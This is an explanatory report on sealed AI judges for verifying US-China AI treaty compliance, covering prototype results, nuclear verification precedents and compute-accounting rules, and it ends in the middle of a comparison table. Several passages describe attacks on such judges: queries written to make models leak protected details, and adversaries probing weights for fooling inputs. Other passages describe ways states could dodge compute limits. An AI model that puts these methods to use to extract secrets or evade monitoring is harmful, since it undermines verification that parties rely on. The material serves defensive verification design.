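# Which AI treaty obligations can a sealed AI judge decide?

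## What is a sealed AI judge, and why would states want only its verdict?

A sealed AI judge is an AI model that examines confidential evidence in an isolated computing environment and releases only an answer from a short list agreed in advance. Researchers have proposed such judges so that states can check each other's compliance with agreements that limit AI development. The inspected state gives the judge its code, logs, data records and models, and the inspecting state receives only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "in breach". Under a mutual treaty, each state both inspects and is inspected. The idea in this form dates from about 2024, and a university team published a working prototype in 2026. No government has announced using one.

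A treaty could cap the size of a training run, ban a type of model design or training data, limit models' capabilities, or forbid certain uses. A sealed judge can help only where someone can turn the obligation into a question that the evidence settles, which is much easier for some of these obligations than for others.

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, using a huge amount of data, until it performs well. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A large training run may take 10²⁵ FLOP or more. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time.

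### Checking a rival's work without reading it

An agreement to limit AI development gives each party a reason to cheat, since a state that secretly continues may gain an advantage over those that comply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask, in effect, how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral deal, when either could use the resources of a state to cheat. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

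The best evidence of compliance is also what a state most wants to hide. Training logs record how big a run was, but also how the model was trained. Code shows whether a model has a forbidden design, but also what its engineers have discovered about making models better. Sharing weights is riskier still, because an inspector who leaves with a copy has the trained model itself. Scher and Thiergart count algorithms, weights and data as the most sensitive information involved. One attraction of the methods they favour, such as limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data, is that inspectors don't need to see any of it.

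Other ways around the problem all have drawbacks. Inspectors can monitor a data centre from outside by measuring its power draw, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that such signals would be reliable if a state tried to disguise them. Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk. Human inspectors who read the code itself would leave knowing what it contained. Cryptographic methods can compute an answer from secret data without revealing the data, but they are slow and suit exact calculations on well-structured inputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) to run a fairly small language model this way.

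A software judge can read code, notes and logs that follow no fixed format, much as a human inspector can, but the parties can erase its memory when it has finished. Nuclear arms control has a rough precedent in the information barrier, a device that measures a secret object such as a warhead and displays only an agreed result.

The inspected state would want only the verdict released because that keeps its code and logs secret. The inspecting state has less obvious reasons to rely on a one-word verdict for its national security. In a mutual treaty a state must grant whatever access it demands, so a government that insists on reading its rival's code has to open its own. Secrecy may also allow a more thorough inspection, because a state that would show foreign inspectors a few redacted logs might let a sealed judge go through everything. The drawback is that the inspecting state cannot follow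 the judge's reasoning. If it suspects a violation and the verdict is "compliant", it cannot check the evidence itself.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose two states have each promised to keep every training run under a stated compute limit, and one of them is due for inspection.

The work starts long before that day. As the inspected state produces its logs, it computes a hash of each file, a short string that a standard algorithm derives from the contents, and sends it to the other side. The same file always gives the same hash, an altered file gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. The hashes therefore commit the inspected state to its records without revealing them, so it cannot secretly rewrite an awkward log once it learns what the inspection will cover. Scher and Thiergart describe a fuller variant, cryptographic escrow, in which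 a state encrypts its whole account at the start and unlocks parts of it later, as talks progress.

Next the two sides give the judge its question. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) lists what the parties to such an arrangement have to settle: the model, the exact prompt, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. Here the prompt would be the treaty clause rewritten as a question, perhaps "Did any training run recorded in this file exceed the agreed total?", and the permitted answers would be "yes", "no" and "inconclusive". In Duddu and He's prototype, a secure processor then hashes the judge's weights and signs the hash together with a random number that the checking party has just supplied. The signature shows that the approved model is running, and the random number shows that nobody has replayed an old signature.

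The evidence file enters the sealed environment encrypted, and the processor decrypts it only inside. Software there compares the files with the hashes sent earlier. The judge reads the logs and code and does any arithmetic the question needs, preferably by writing and running a short program. It may produce many pages of working, all of which stay inside.

At the end, a separate filter made of ordinary code releases the judge's output only if it matches one of the three permitted answers. The processor signs a record linking the answer to this judge, this question and these hashed files, so that either state can later confirm that the verdict came from the inspection they agreed to. The operators then clear the environment's memory. The inspecting state learns only a one-word verdict, but even that reveals some information, and a long series of questions could reveal a good deal.

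### From a table entry to a working prototype

In Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report, the sealed AI judge appears only as two entries in long tables of possible mechanisms. One entry, "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", covers any arrangement in which an AI system works on sensitive data and outputs only a non-sensitive result. Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" loosely, for procedures that reveal whether a claim is true and little else. They rated the mechanism's feasibility as medium and put it one to four years away. But they cautioned that models would have to become harder to manipulate through their inputs, and that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

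The "Evaluations Bot" is a special case, an AI system that two countries design together to test each other's models. Testing a model well can take repeated experiments and even further training, with direct access to the weights. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to trust a foreign government's staff with that much access. If both countries help build the bot, both could be satisfied that it is competent and has no hidden channel for leaking secrets.

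Two months later, Shumailov and colleagues arrived at much the same design through cryptography, without treaties in mind, and called it a trusted capable model environment. Their simplest example is an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their fortunes. Both give their figures to a model that can output only "first" or "second". Another example is closer to an inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, so the two agree on a model and a prompt. The model gets access to the code and the database, and can output only YES or NO.

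They acknowledge that a cryptographic protocol comes with a proof, while confidence in a model's answers rests on experience with that model. They think part of this gap is permanent, because a request in ordinary language does not always correspond to one exact function. The same problem applies to treaty clauses, which are also written in ordinary language. In a small test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a light model from 2024, whether the colouring of a graph obeyed a simple rule. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Those results are little evidence about the models of late 2026. They also found that the model more often wrote correct code for checking the colouring. This finding is still relevant, because it suggests leaving exact calculation to programs and using the model for material that has to be read and interpreted.

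Duddu and He, of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo, built and measured a version in September 2026. It ran on one graphics processor with hardware that shields a computation from the machine's own operator, and they tested it on three tasks:

- answering questions about one party's private document (250 documents, 1,250 questions);
- finding the categories that the private collections of several parties have in common (250 encyclopedia abstracts in 14 classes);
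- answering questions from a private database (1,000 passages, 250 queries).

They tried three open models on each task, first without safeguards and then with two: extra training that teaches the model to withhold protected details even under attack, and a second model that checks every answer and rewrites any that disclose them. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when an answer contains the right content and lower when it contains anything extra. They measured leakage as the share of released answers that disclosed a protected detail, outright or in paraphrase, when an attacker had written the query to extract it. The ranges below cover the three models.

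| Task | F1, bare model | F1, with safeguards | Leaks under attack, bare | Leaks under attack, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Shared categories | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Questions on a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

Without the safeguards, two of the three models revealed the secret in at least 99% of attacks on every task, even though all three ran inside the same protected hardware. So protected hardware doesn't stop a model from revealing what it has read. The safeguards removed nearly all of the leakage with little loss of accuracy, except for one model whose accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the second task. Signing the records added less than 0.2% to the running time.

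These numbers don't translate directly into the reliability of a treaty judge. F1 measures how closely an answer to a quiz question overlaps with a reference answer, not the share of verdicts that are right. The texts were public benchmarks. The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, so that everything would fit on one processor, and a leading model would presumably do better. Duddu and He call their leakage rates a lower bound, because a software detector decided which names, places and dates counted as secret, and any leaks of details it missed weren't counted. However, the prototype released free text, which leaves far more room for leaks than a treaty judge's choice among three words. The prototype also reads the whole database for every batch of queries, to hide from the machine's operator which records mattered. Duddu and He consider that prohibitive beyond about 100,000 records, and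 an evidence file with years of training logs could easily be larger.

The system must also be secure against a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced government. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the parties can fully verify a model only if they have access to its weights, but an adversary with the weights can privately test inputs until it finds some that fool the model. Other research covers these problems, and they are separate from the question of which obligations a judge could decide if everything around it worked. The rest of this report therefore assumes that the evidence is genuine and complete, that both states can trust the judge to be honest (though it may still make mistakes), and that the room is secure.

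### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty yet limits frontier AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, from March 2026, describes an agreement as something world leaders might one day reach. Since then there has only been discussion, mainly between the United States and China.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Their governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chow adds that in July former officials were arguing that such talks give Washington a useful view of China's progress and weak points in AI. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

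Xi's state visit to the United States followed within days. Before the visit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. The two countries agreed only to a standing dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety while announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

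The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the countries would go on competing but share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods would help prepare for a sealed judge, since two states that test models differently will struggle to agree on what a judge should test. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). Neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and until one of them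 does, nobody can write the question for a judge to answer.

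## What makes an obligation answerable with yes or no?

Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but they did not specify which decisions or what counts as involvement. Two honest inspectors with full access to the same command system could disagree about whether an officer who approves forty targets with one click is involved, and an AI judge would be no better able to settle the question.

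An obligation becomes answerable once the parties have filled each gap of this kind with something the evidence can settle. The result is a verdict question, and a complete one has seven parts:

- the thing judged, such as a training run, a model or a data set;
- the property it must have or must not have;
- the way the judge establishes that property, such as a sum or a test;
- the cut-off, if the property comes in degrees;
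- the period the question covers;
- the evidence file the judge may use;
- the permitted answers, and what each one means.

A question that is missing even one part may have no clear answer. If the parties don't state a method, for instance, two competent analysts can get different totals from the same logs without either making a mistake.

### Rewriting a ban on "dangerously powerful" training

Suppose a draft treaty includes the sentence "No party shall carry out dangerously powerful training." The intention is clear enough, but the sentence contains almost none of the seven parts.

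"Training" could mean a whole research programme, a single run, or a later round of training on a finished model. If the negotiators choose the training run, and define it as all the training that goes into one model's weights, the judge can go through the logs run by run. The negotiators would still need to specify what it should look for.

"Dangerously powerful" is harder, because how dangerous a model is depends on who uses it and with what safeguards, and experts disagree about both. The negotiators need a property that they can find in the evidence file and that tracks danger reasonably well. Total compute is the usual choice, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, make the same substitution in a proposed agreement between a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The agreement aims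 to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, and one of its main restrictions is on the scale of training. It would also restrict "dangerous AI research", but the negotiators would still have to find a substitute for "dangerous" in that restriction.

A compute total needs a counting rule, since people can disagree about whether to include failed attempts or data preparation. The question can refer to an annex that contains the rule, but it also needs a cut-off, for example 10²⁵ FLOP.

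The question should cover every run that was active during the inspection period and count each run's compute from its start. If inspections take place every six months and each covers only the runs that began since the last one, a state can start a huge run just before an inspection. The run is still small at that inspection, and the next one excludes it because it began too early.

With the evidence file and the answers added, the question might read:

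> Do the files State A deposited for this inspection record any training run that was active between 1 January and 30 June 2028 and used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, counted from the run's start by the method in Annex 1? Answer "yes" if any run meets both conditions. Answer "inconclusive" if no run clearly meets both but the records of at least one are too incomplete to tell. Otherwise answer "no".

A judge can decide whether a model used more than a set number of operations, but a promise to stay under that limit is no longer quite the one the parties first made. A state could train a small model on pathogen data, and the judge would correctly find that it had not exceeded the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats showing that such a limit addresses the original worry as a separate unsolved problem, which remains even if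 inspectors can be certain that a model stayed under the limit. The alternative is to keep a broad word in the treaty and leave its meaning to whoever decides the case, which has its own drawbacks.

### Six lights for a piece of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have already had to write yes-or-no questions about objects they were not allowed to see. In the 1990s the United States began helping Russia build a store at Mayak for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. Inspectors would usually check this by measuring the material's radiation, but those measurements reveal its mass and composition, which Russia keeps secret.

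American laboratories avoided revealing secret measurements by checking for attributes, which are properties that an instrument can report as present or absent without giving the number behind them. The detectors and computers sat behind an information barrier, where software compared each secret measurement with a threshold that was not secret. The inspector saw a green light if the object had the attribute and a red light if it didn't.

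On 16 August 2000, Russian officials at Los Alamos watched an attribute measurement system examine a real American pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that the system checked six attributes in about an hour. A true weapon component should have all six.

| Attribute | Green light if | Also in the Trilateral Initiative? |
|---|---|---|
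| Plutonium is present | gamma rays at plutonium's characteristic energies stand well clear of the background | Yes |
| It is of weapons type | there is less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 | Yes |
| There is enough of it | the mass is above 500 grams | Yes, with the threshold left open |
| It is old | the plutonium was chemically separated before 1 January 1997 | No |
| It is not oxide | the signs of oxide are below an agreed level | No |
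| It is symmetrical | the reading on each of eight banks of detectors is within 15% of their average | No |

The Americans first ran the system in an open mode on two unclassified samples, so the Russian visitors could compare the lights with the full readings. They then measured the pit, which showed all the characteristics its owners had declared. Afterwards the Russians picked one of the two samples to be measured again with the barrier closed.

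The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, to look for a way to put surplus weapons material under international inspection. Its experts agreed on three attributes but not on a minimum amount of plutonium. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, expected that the parties would have to set the minimum separately for each stock of material. A Russian-built successor, which its makers demonstrated at Sarov in June 2009, set it at 2 kilograms. These were all demonstrations, so they are better evidence that the questions can be asked than that governments would rely on the answers.

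### Choosing a property that both sides can discuss

Choosing the attributes took a good deal of compromise. Johnson, a Los Alamos physicist, sets out four requirements in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (2000). An attribute must help separate the objects the agreement admits from those it excludes. An instrument must be able to measure it in a reasonable time. The two sides must be able to discuss it, which they can't do if its existence is secret. And the measurement should collect as little extra information as possible.

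Several candidate attributes proved hard to measure. Weapon designers add a little gallium to plutonium metal, so the team hoped to test for gallium. They dropped that attribute because their detectors couldn't find a clear sign of gallium even in samples known to contain it. They also wanted to show that the plutonium was metal, but found that no radiation measurement proves this directly for a piece of unknown shape. They could look for evidence of oxide, so the attribute became "absence of oxide". A slightly different set of objects meets that condition, but the instrument could test for it.

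The published accounts state the oxide threshold in two ways. Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development*, gives it as a property of the material, less than 10% oxide. Johnson gives it as an instrument reading, a cut-off of 0.5 on a neutron signal, and adds that the team had to find the cut-off by measuring samples because impurities and moisture shift the signal. The parties to an AI treaty could differ in the same way, with one thinking it had agreed to a fact about a model and the other to a score on a test.

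The team chose a ratio of one-tenth for diplomatic reasons. The United States had published its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treated its own as sensitive, so the team picked a round number that referred to neither. The number also suited the measurement. Because the time for counting gamma rays was short, a measured ratio might be off by about 10%. American weapons plutonium lies far below one-tenth and reactor plutonium is at about one-quarter, so an error of that size couldn't make one look like the other. A threshold close to either group would occasionally have produced a wrong result.

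The 500-gram threshold was harmless for a similar reason. The United States had already declassified the fact that every American pit containing plutonium holds at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about the design from a green light.

### Matching an object to a reference

Inspectors can also use a template instead of thresholds on individual properties. They measure one object that both sides accept as genuine, store its radiation pattern, and check whether later objects match it. Bukharin describes a system at the American Pantex plant that records an object's gamma rays in a few seconds and can identify whether a pit or warhead is of a particular type, though it can't distinguish two warheads of the same type.

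A template must allow for harmless differences. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes a version from Sandia National Laboratories that divides the gamma-ray spectrum into bands. Some bands must agree with the template within 1% and others within 20%. The comparison ignores a few, for example because the amount of an isotope varies between pieces of plutonium. To stop anyone swapping the template, the system signs it with a digital key generated from two random numbers, one from each side.

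Templates are more precise than attributes, and the parties don't have to negotiate a mass or a ratio. But they must store highly secret data between inspections, and the scheme works only if the first object was a real warhead. Partly because of these problems, American work moved mostly to attributes from 1999. With attributes, however, a red light alone gives inspectors very little information about what went wrong.

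### Two forms of question about AI

Both methods carry over to AI. The AI version of an attribute is a property test, such as "Does this model answer more than 60% of the questions in test T correctly?" or the compute question above. Johnson's requirements apply with little change. For example, if a treaty banned a training technique that only one state had discovered, naming it in the negotiations would reveal it to the other states.

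The inspecting state would also have reason to want an open mode. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede that red and green lights alone give an inspector little confidence. They recommend designing the system jointly and running exactly the same measurements on objects that both sides may examine. Similarly, both states could ask a sealed judge the same question about practice files they can read, and compare its verdicts with their own.

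For AI, the equivalent of a template is a list of approved models. The parties store a hash of each model's weights, and the question becomes "Was every model that ran on these chips during this period on the list?" A list of hashes has an advantage over a stored template because it is not a secret worth stealing. But the match must be exact, so if a developer retrains a model slightly to fix a security flaw, its hash changes and the corrected model fails the check. The parties could allow small differences, as the Sandia system does, but they would then need a measure of difference and a cut-off.

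Checking whether a model is on an approved list gives the same result whoever does it, and ordinary software can do it without an AI judge. Such software can't decide whether a new model is safe enough to add to the list, or whether what a listed model wrote is evidence of a forbidden use. A set of questions about a virus might come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and a keyword search won't reliably distinguish them, especially if the user is disguising the purpose. An AI judge can attempt both decisions, but its answers are interpretations that another judge might not share.

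The parties can reduce how often they need such interpretations by deciding once, using tests and human experts, whether each new model belongs on the list. Daily inspections would then only check models against the list. Disputes would mostly be about additions to the list, which are infrequent and which both governments can prepare for. This doesn't help with forbidden uses, because there are new conversations to interpret every day.

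Software that repeats a list check on the same files five years later will get the same result, but a more capable judge that rereads old conversations may find a violation that an earlier judge missed. This is a good reason to keep the files, since a state that wants to hide something would have to fool future judges as well. It also means that a "compliant" verdict on a matter of interpretation is never quite final.

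Whichever form the parties choose, a sealed AI judge should answer "inconclusive" only when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and a crash should produce a different message. Sandia's portable attribute system could display "yes", "no" or "failure". The early Los Alamos prototypes couldn't report the cause of a fault while the barrier was closed. Langner and colleagues report that the engineers spent a great deal of time tracking down problems that appeared only then, and suggest giving fault codes to the host alone.

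### One forbidden event, or every workload

Some obligations forbid a particular kind of event, such as a training run above a limit or the release of a certain model's weights. If the judge finds one such event in the file, it can answer "yes, there was a breach" without reading further. To answer "no", it must cover the whole file, but it can skim anything plainly too small or of the wrong type. A computing job it can't identify usually doesn't matter if it used little compute.

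Other duties cover every workload, or job, that runs on the chips. Amodo, an engineering firm that works on verification hardware, gives an example in its blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the claim that certain compute is used only for inference (running a finished model) and not for training. To check this claim, the judge has to classify every job, and any job it can't identify is a possible breach, however small. MIRI thinks that AI systems with the right abilities and supporting software could classify workloads this way. The parties still need to decide in advance what the verdict should be if the judge can classify all but ten of a million jobs.

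Treaty drafters could rewrite the duty as a share, such as requiring that at least 99.9% of jobs be inference. This also makes random sampling possible. If a fraction *p* of the jobs break the rule and the judge examines *n* jobs chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of jobs break the rule, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding a violation, and if 0.1% do, the same chance takes about 3,000 samples. These figures barely depend on the total number of jobs, so the judge needs about the same number of samples as data centres grow. They assume that the judge recognises any violation it examines.

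Sampling is poor at finding rare events. If one job in a million breaks the rule, a sample of 3,000 jobs has a 0.3% chance of including it. So if a single small act can break a duty, the judge has to read every record. A large training run is much easier to find because it occupies many chips for weeks. If its jobs make up 1% of the records, 300 random samples will probably include at least one of them.

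Baker and colleagues limit their proposals for the same reason. They think methods that monitor large-scale computing could verify rules about 90% of a frontier model's training data. Those methods might not be able to verify a rule about 100% of the data, because a developer could break it with a small amount of compute.

### From governance goals to checkable claims

Researchers have begun to do this rewriting for whole areas of policy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., Safe AI Forum, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and then how to check them. It treats three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, as complementary. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could agree on them.

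Baker and colleagues (2025) consider a range of goals and ask whether each rule can be stated as a measurable property of a model, its data or its code. Their answers are deliberately rough, and most leave something for negotiators to define.

| Rule | Restated as a claim about models, data or code | Still to define |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models regularly for security risks | Evaluations took place at set intervals of training compute or benchmark performance | Which tests, and how often |
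| Stop work on a model whose risks are unmanageable | Nobody trained a better model from it or used it to produce new output at scale | "Unmanageable" |
| Give other countries access to one's best model | The shared model outperforms the developer's other models | The measure of performance |
| Restrict models specialised for military purposes | Training data stayed within limits, for example on weapons data | Which data count |
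| Disclose the training compute of frontier models | The declared figure follows from the model's architecture and training data | How to count |

The rule on halting work can be restated this way only in part. A judge could check from the training records whether a new model descends from the banned one, but only after somebody had decided that the old model's risks were unmanageable. Baker and colleagues point out that a small model is often enough for a narrow military task, so under the military rule a state could comply with limits on its largest models and still have the weapon the other side feared. The compute rule is the most promising of the five for a sealed judge, because once the parties have agreed how to count compute, the judge only has to do arithmetic.

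## Can a judge tell whether a compute limit was broken?

A compute limit looks like the easiest obligation for a sealed judge to decide, because the formulas for calculating total compute from training logs are public. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses FLOP limits partly for this reason. It also points out that a numerical cap avoids disputes about what a word means.

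A judge can tell whether a compute limit was broken only once the parties agree on which compute counts toward it. The sample question about 10²⁵ FLOP left that to an annex, and most of the difficulty is in writing that annex.

### Two ways to estimate one run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out an official method for estimating training compute, either from a company's chips or from the model. Companies need this estimate because, under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

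The chip formula is *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*. Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed, and *U* is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 23.4 days, or about 2.02 million seconds. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and these average 40% of that:

10,000 × 2.02×10⁶ × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 8×10²⁴ FLOP

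A judge can read the first three numbers from purchase records, job logs and the chip's specification. Utilisation is harder to determine, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a log may show that a chip was busy without showing how many operations it did. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, and using that figure instead of 40% raises this run's total to almost exactly 10²⁵ operations.

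The model formula avoids that problem. For a standard language model, *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion weights and 13.3 trillion training tokens, *C* ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.33×10¹³, which is again about 8×10²⁴.

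However, this formula fits only models that use every weight for every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so a judge would have to read the code to find out how many.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify a declared total. A sealed judge could run both and look into any large gap. Some gaps have innocent causes. For example, developers often make chips repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, to save memory. The chip formula includes these repeats but the model formula doesn't, and the Commission lets companies leave them out.

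### What belongs in the total

Both formulas measure a single run, but a finished model usually depends on many. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry that developers will game any narrow definition of what counts. They propose seven principles:

- count all the compute and technical costs a developer spends on the way to the final system;
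- leave out what it cost to make free, openly available resources that already existed;
- leave out work that only reduces risks to society;
- accept reasonable estimates;
- require itemised reports that an auditor can check;
- set separate limits on cost and on compute;
- update the limits and the methods regularly, for example every quarter or half-year.

The itemised report would suit a sealed judge well because the judge could check every entry against the logs. The report lists each activity with its purpose, the calculation and a justification for anything left out. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing this much detail with regulators is a security risk, which a sealed judge would reduce. The exemption for safety work is harder to apply. Training a model to refuse criminal requests may count as safety work, but a developer could also describe ordinary improvements as safety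 work, and the judge would have to tell the two apart.

**Failed runs.** Engineers test many ideas before a large run and abandon some large runs halfway. The Commission doesn't count compute if its only contribution was what people learned from it. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned branches of a project, because excluding them lets a developer hide much of its work. If a treaty follows the Commission, the judge has to check that nobody reused the weights or data from a run the developer calls a failure.

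**Generated data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. But it excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer throws away, so someone has to distinguish a failed experiment from a batch with a high rejection rate. It also excludes the compute for publicly accessible data, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it generates. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators should still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance in the previous six months.

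In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the compute can go into producing the attempts, which uses the same kind of calculation as ordinary use of the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which puts reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, explicitly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the attempts count. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, which would include the attempts, but it leaves out the training of any separate model that does the scoring.

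Distillation lets a small model learn from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher, with little compute. Casper and colleagues consider this the most important loophole. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training the stronger model it partly learned from. They credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting the compute used to train the teacher, but the version published in July 2025 leaves it out.

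Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a much wider rule. It counts every computation, including data preparation, that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. If the data came from another AI model, the count continues back through that model until it reaches material that a human has significantly changed. This closes the loophole, but the judge would have to decide which human edits were significant, possibly for billions of web pages. The rule can also give odd results, such as a tiny phone model breaking a limit of 10²⁵ operations because it learned from a teacher that had already used 10²⁵.

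Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, and an unrelated company buys it and trains it further with 2.9×10²⁴, for a total of 1.19×10²⁵. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 3×10²⁴. So neither company would have to report crossing 10²⁵. That may be reasonable in a law that allocates duties among companies, but a treaty binds a state for everyone in its jurisdiction, so it should count all the compute used to train a model, even if the model changes owners.

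Counting the original model's compute every time also has a drawback. Many models' weights are already public, and Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to make those models, partly because records of their development are often poor. A treaty could instead cap the additional training, as MIRI's does.

**Merged models.** Developers can average the weights of two models to make a third, which takes almost no compute. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the models that went into the merged one, but doesn't say what to do when those models share an ancestor. If a developer trains a base model with 6×10²⁴ FLOP, trains two versions of it with another 10²⁴ FLOP each and merges them, the total is 8×10²⁴ FLOP if the base counts once and 1.4×10²⁵ if it counts twice.

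Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips in different places could together carry out one large run. The log from any one site would show only a modest job, so the judge needs every site's records and a way to link jobs that worked on the same weights. Compute can also add up over time. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the first large run, including updates after release, as part of the same model's life. A developer that starts at 9×10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10²³ on each monthly update would reach 10²⁵ in ten months. If a treaty instead limits each run separately, the updates are not added together, but a state can train up to the limit, stop and begin a "new" run on the same weights.

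**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips can run faster by using shorter, less exact numbers. The Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its precision, and the California Legislature counts integer and floating-point operations alike. Scher and colleagues use either the number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to the length of the numbers, a 32-bit operation counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one. None of these rules counts a low-precision operation as less than one. The judge must still put the peak speed for the precision used into the chip formula, since an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

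### Three sets of rules compared

The Commission and the California Legislature use compute to decide which companies have extra duties. Scher and colleagues would use it to ban training, and they spread the rules over several articles.

Article II defines the terms and sets three limits. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must submit its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Article IV also lets the treaty's technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, so the judge would need a list of authorisations.

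Article V supports these limits by requiring states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can change the limits at once if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. So a judge also needs to know which limit was in force on the day of the run.

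A numerical rule can be unclear about which training runs it covers. Article IV applies the 10²³ FLOP limit to "any post-training run", but Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5×10²³ FLOP and then uses 2×10²³ for reinforcement learning. The total stays under the 10²⁴ limit, but the reinforcement learning breaks the 10²³ limit if the judge follows the text and complies if the judge follows the notes.

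| | European Commission | California Legislature | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
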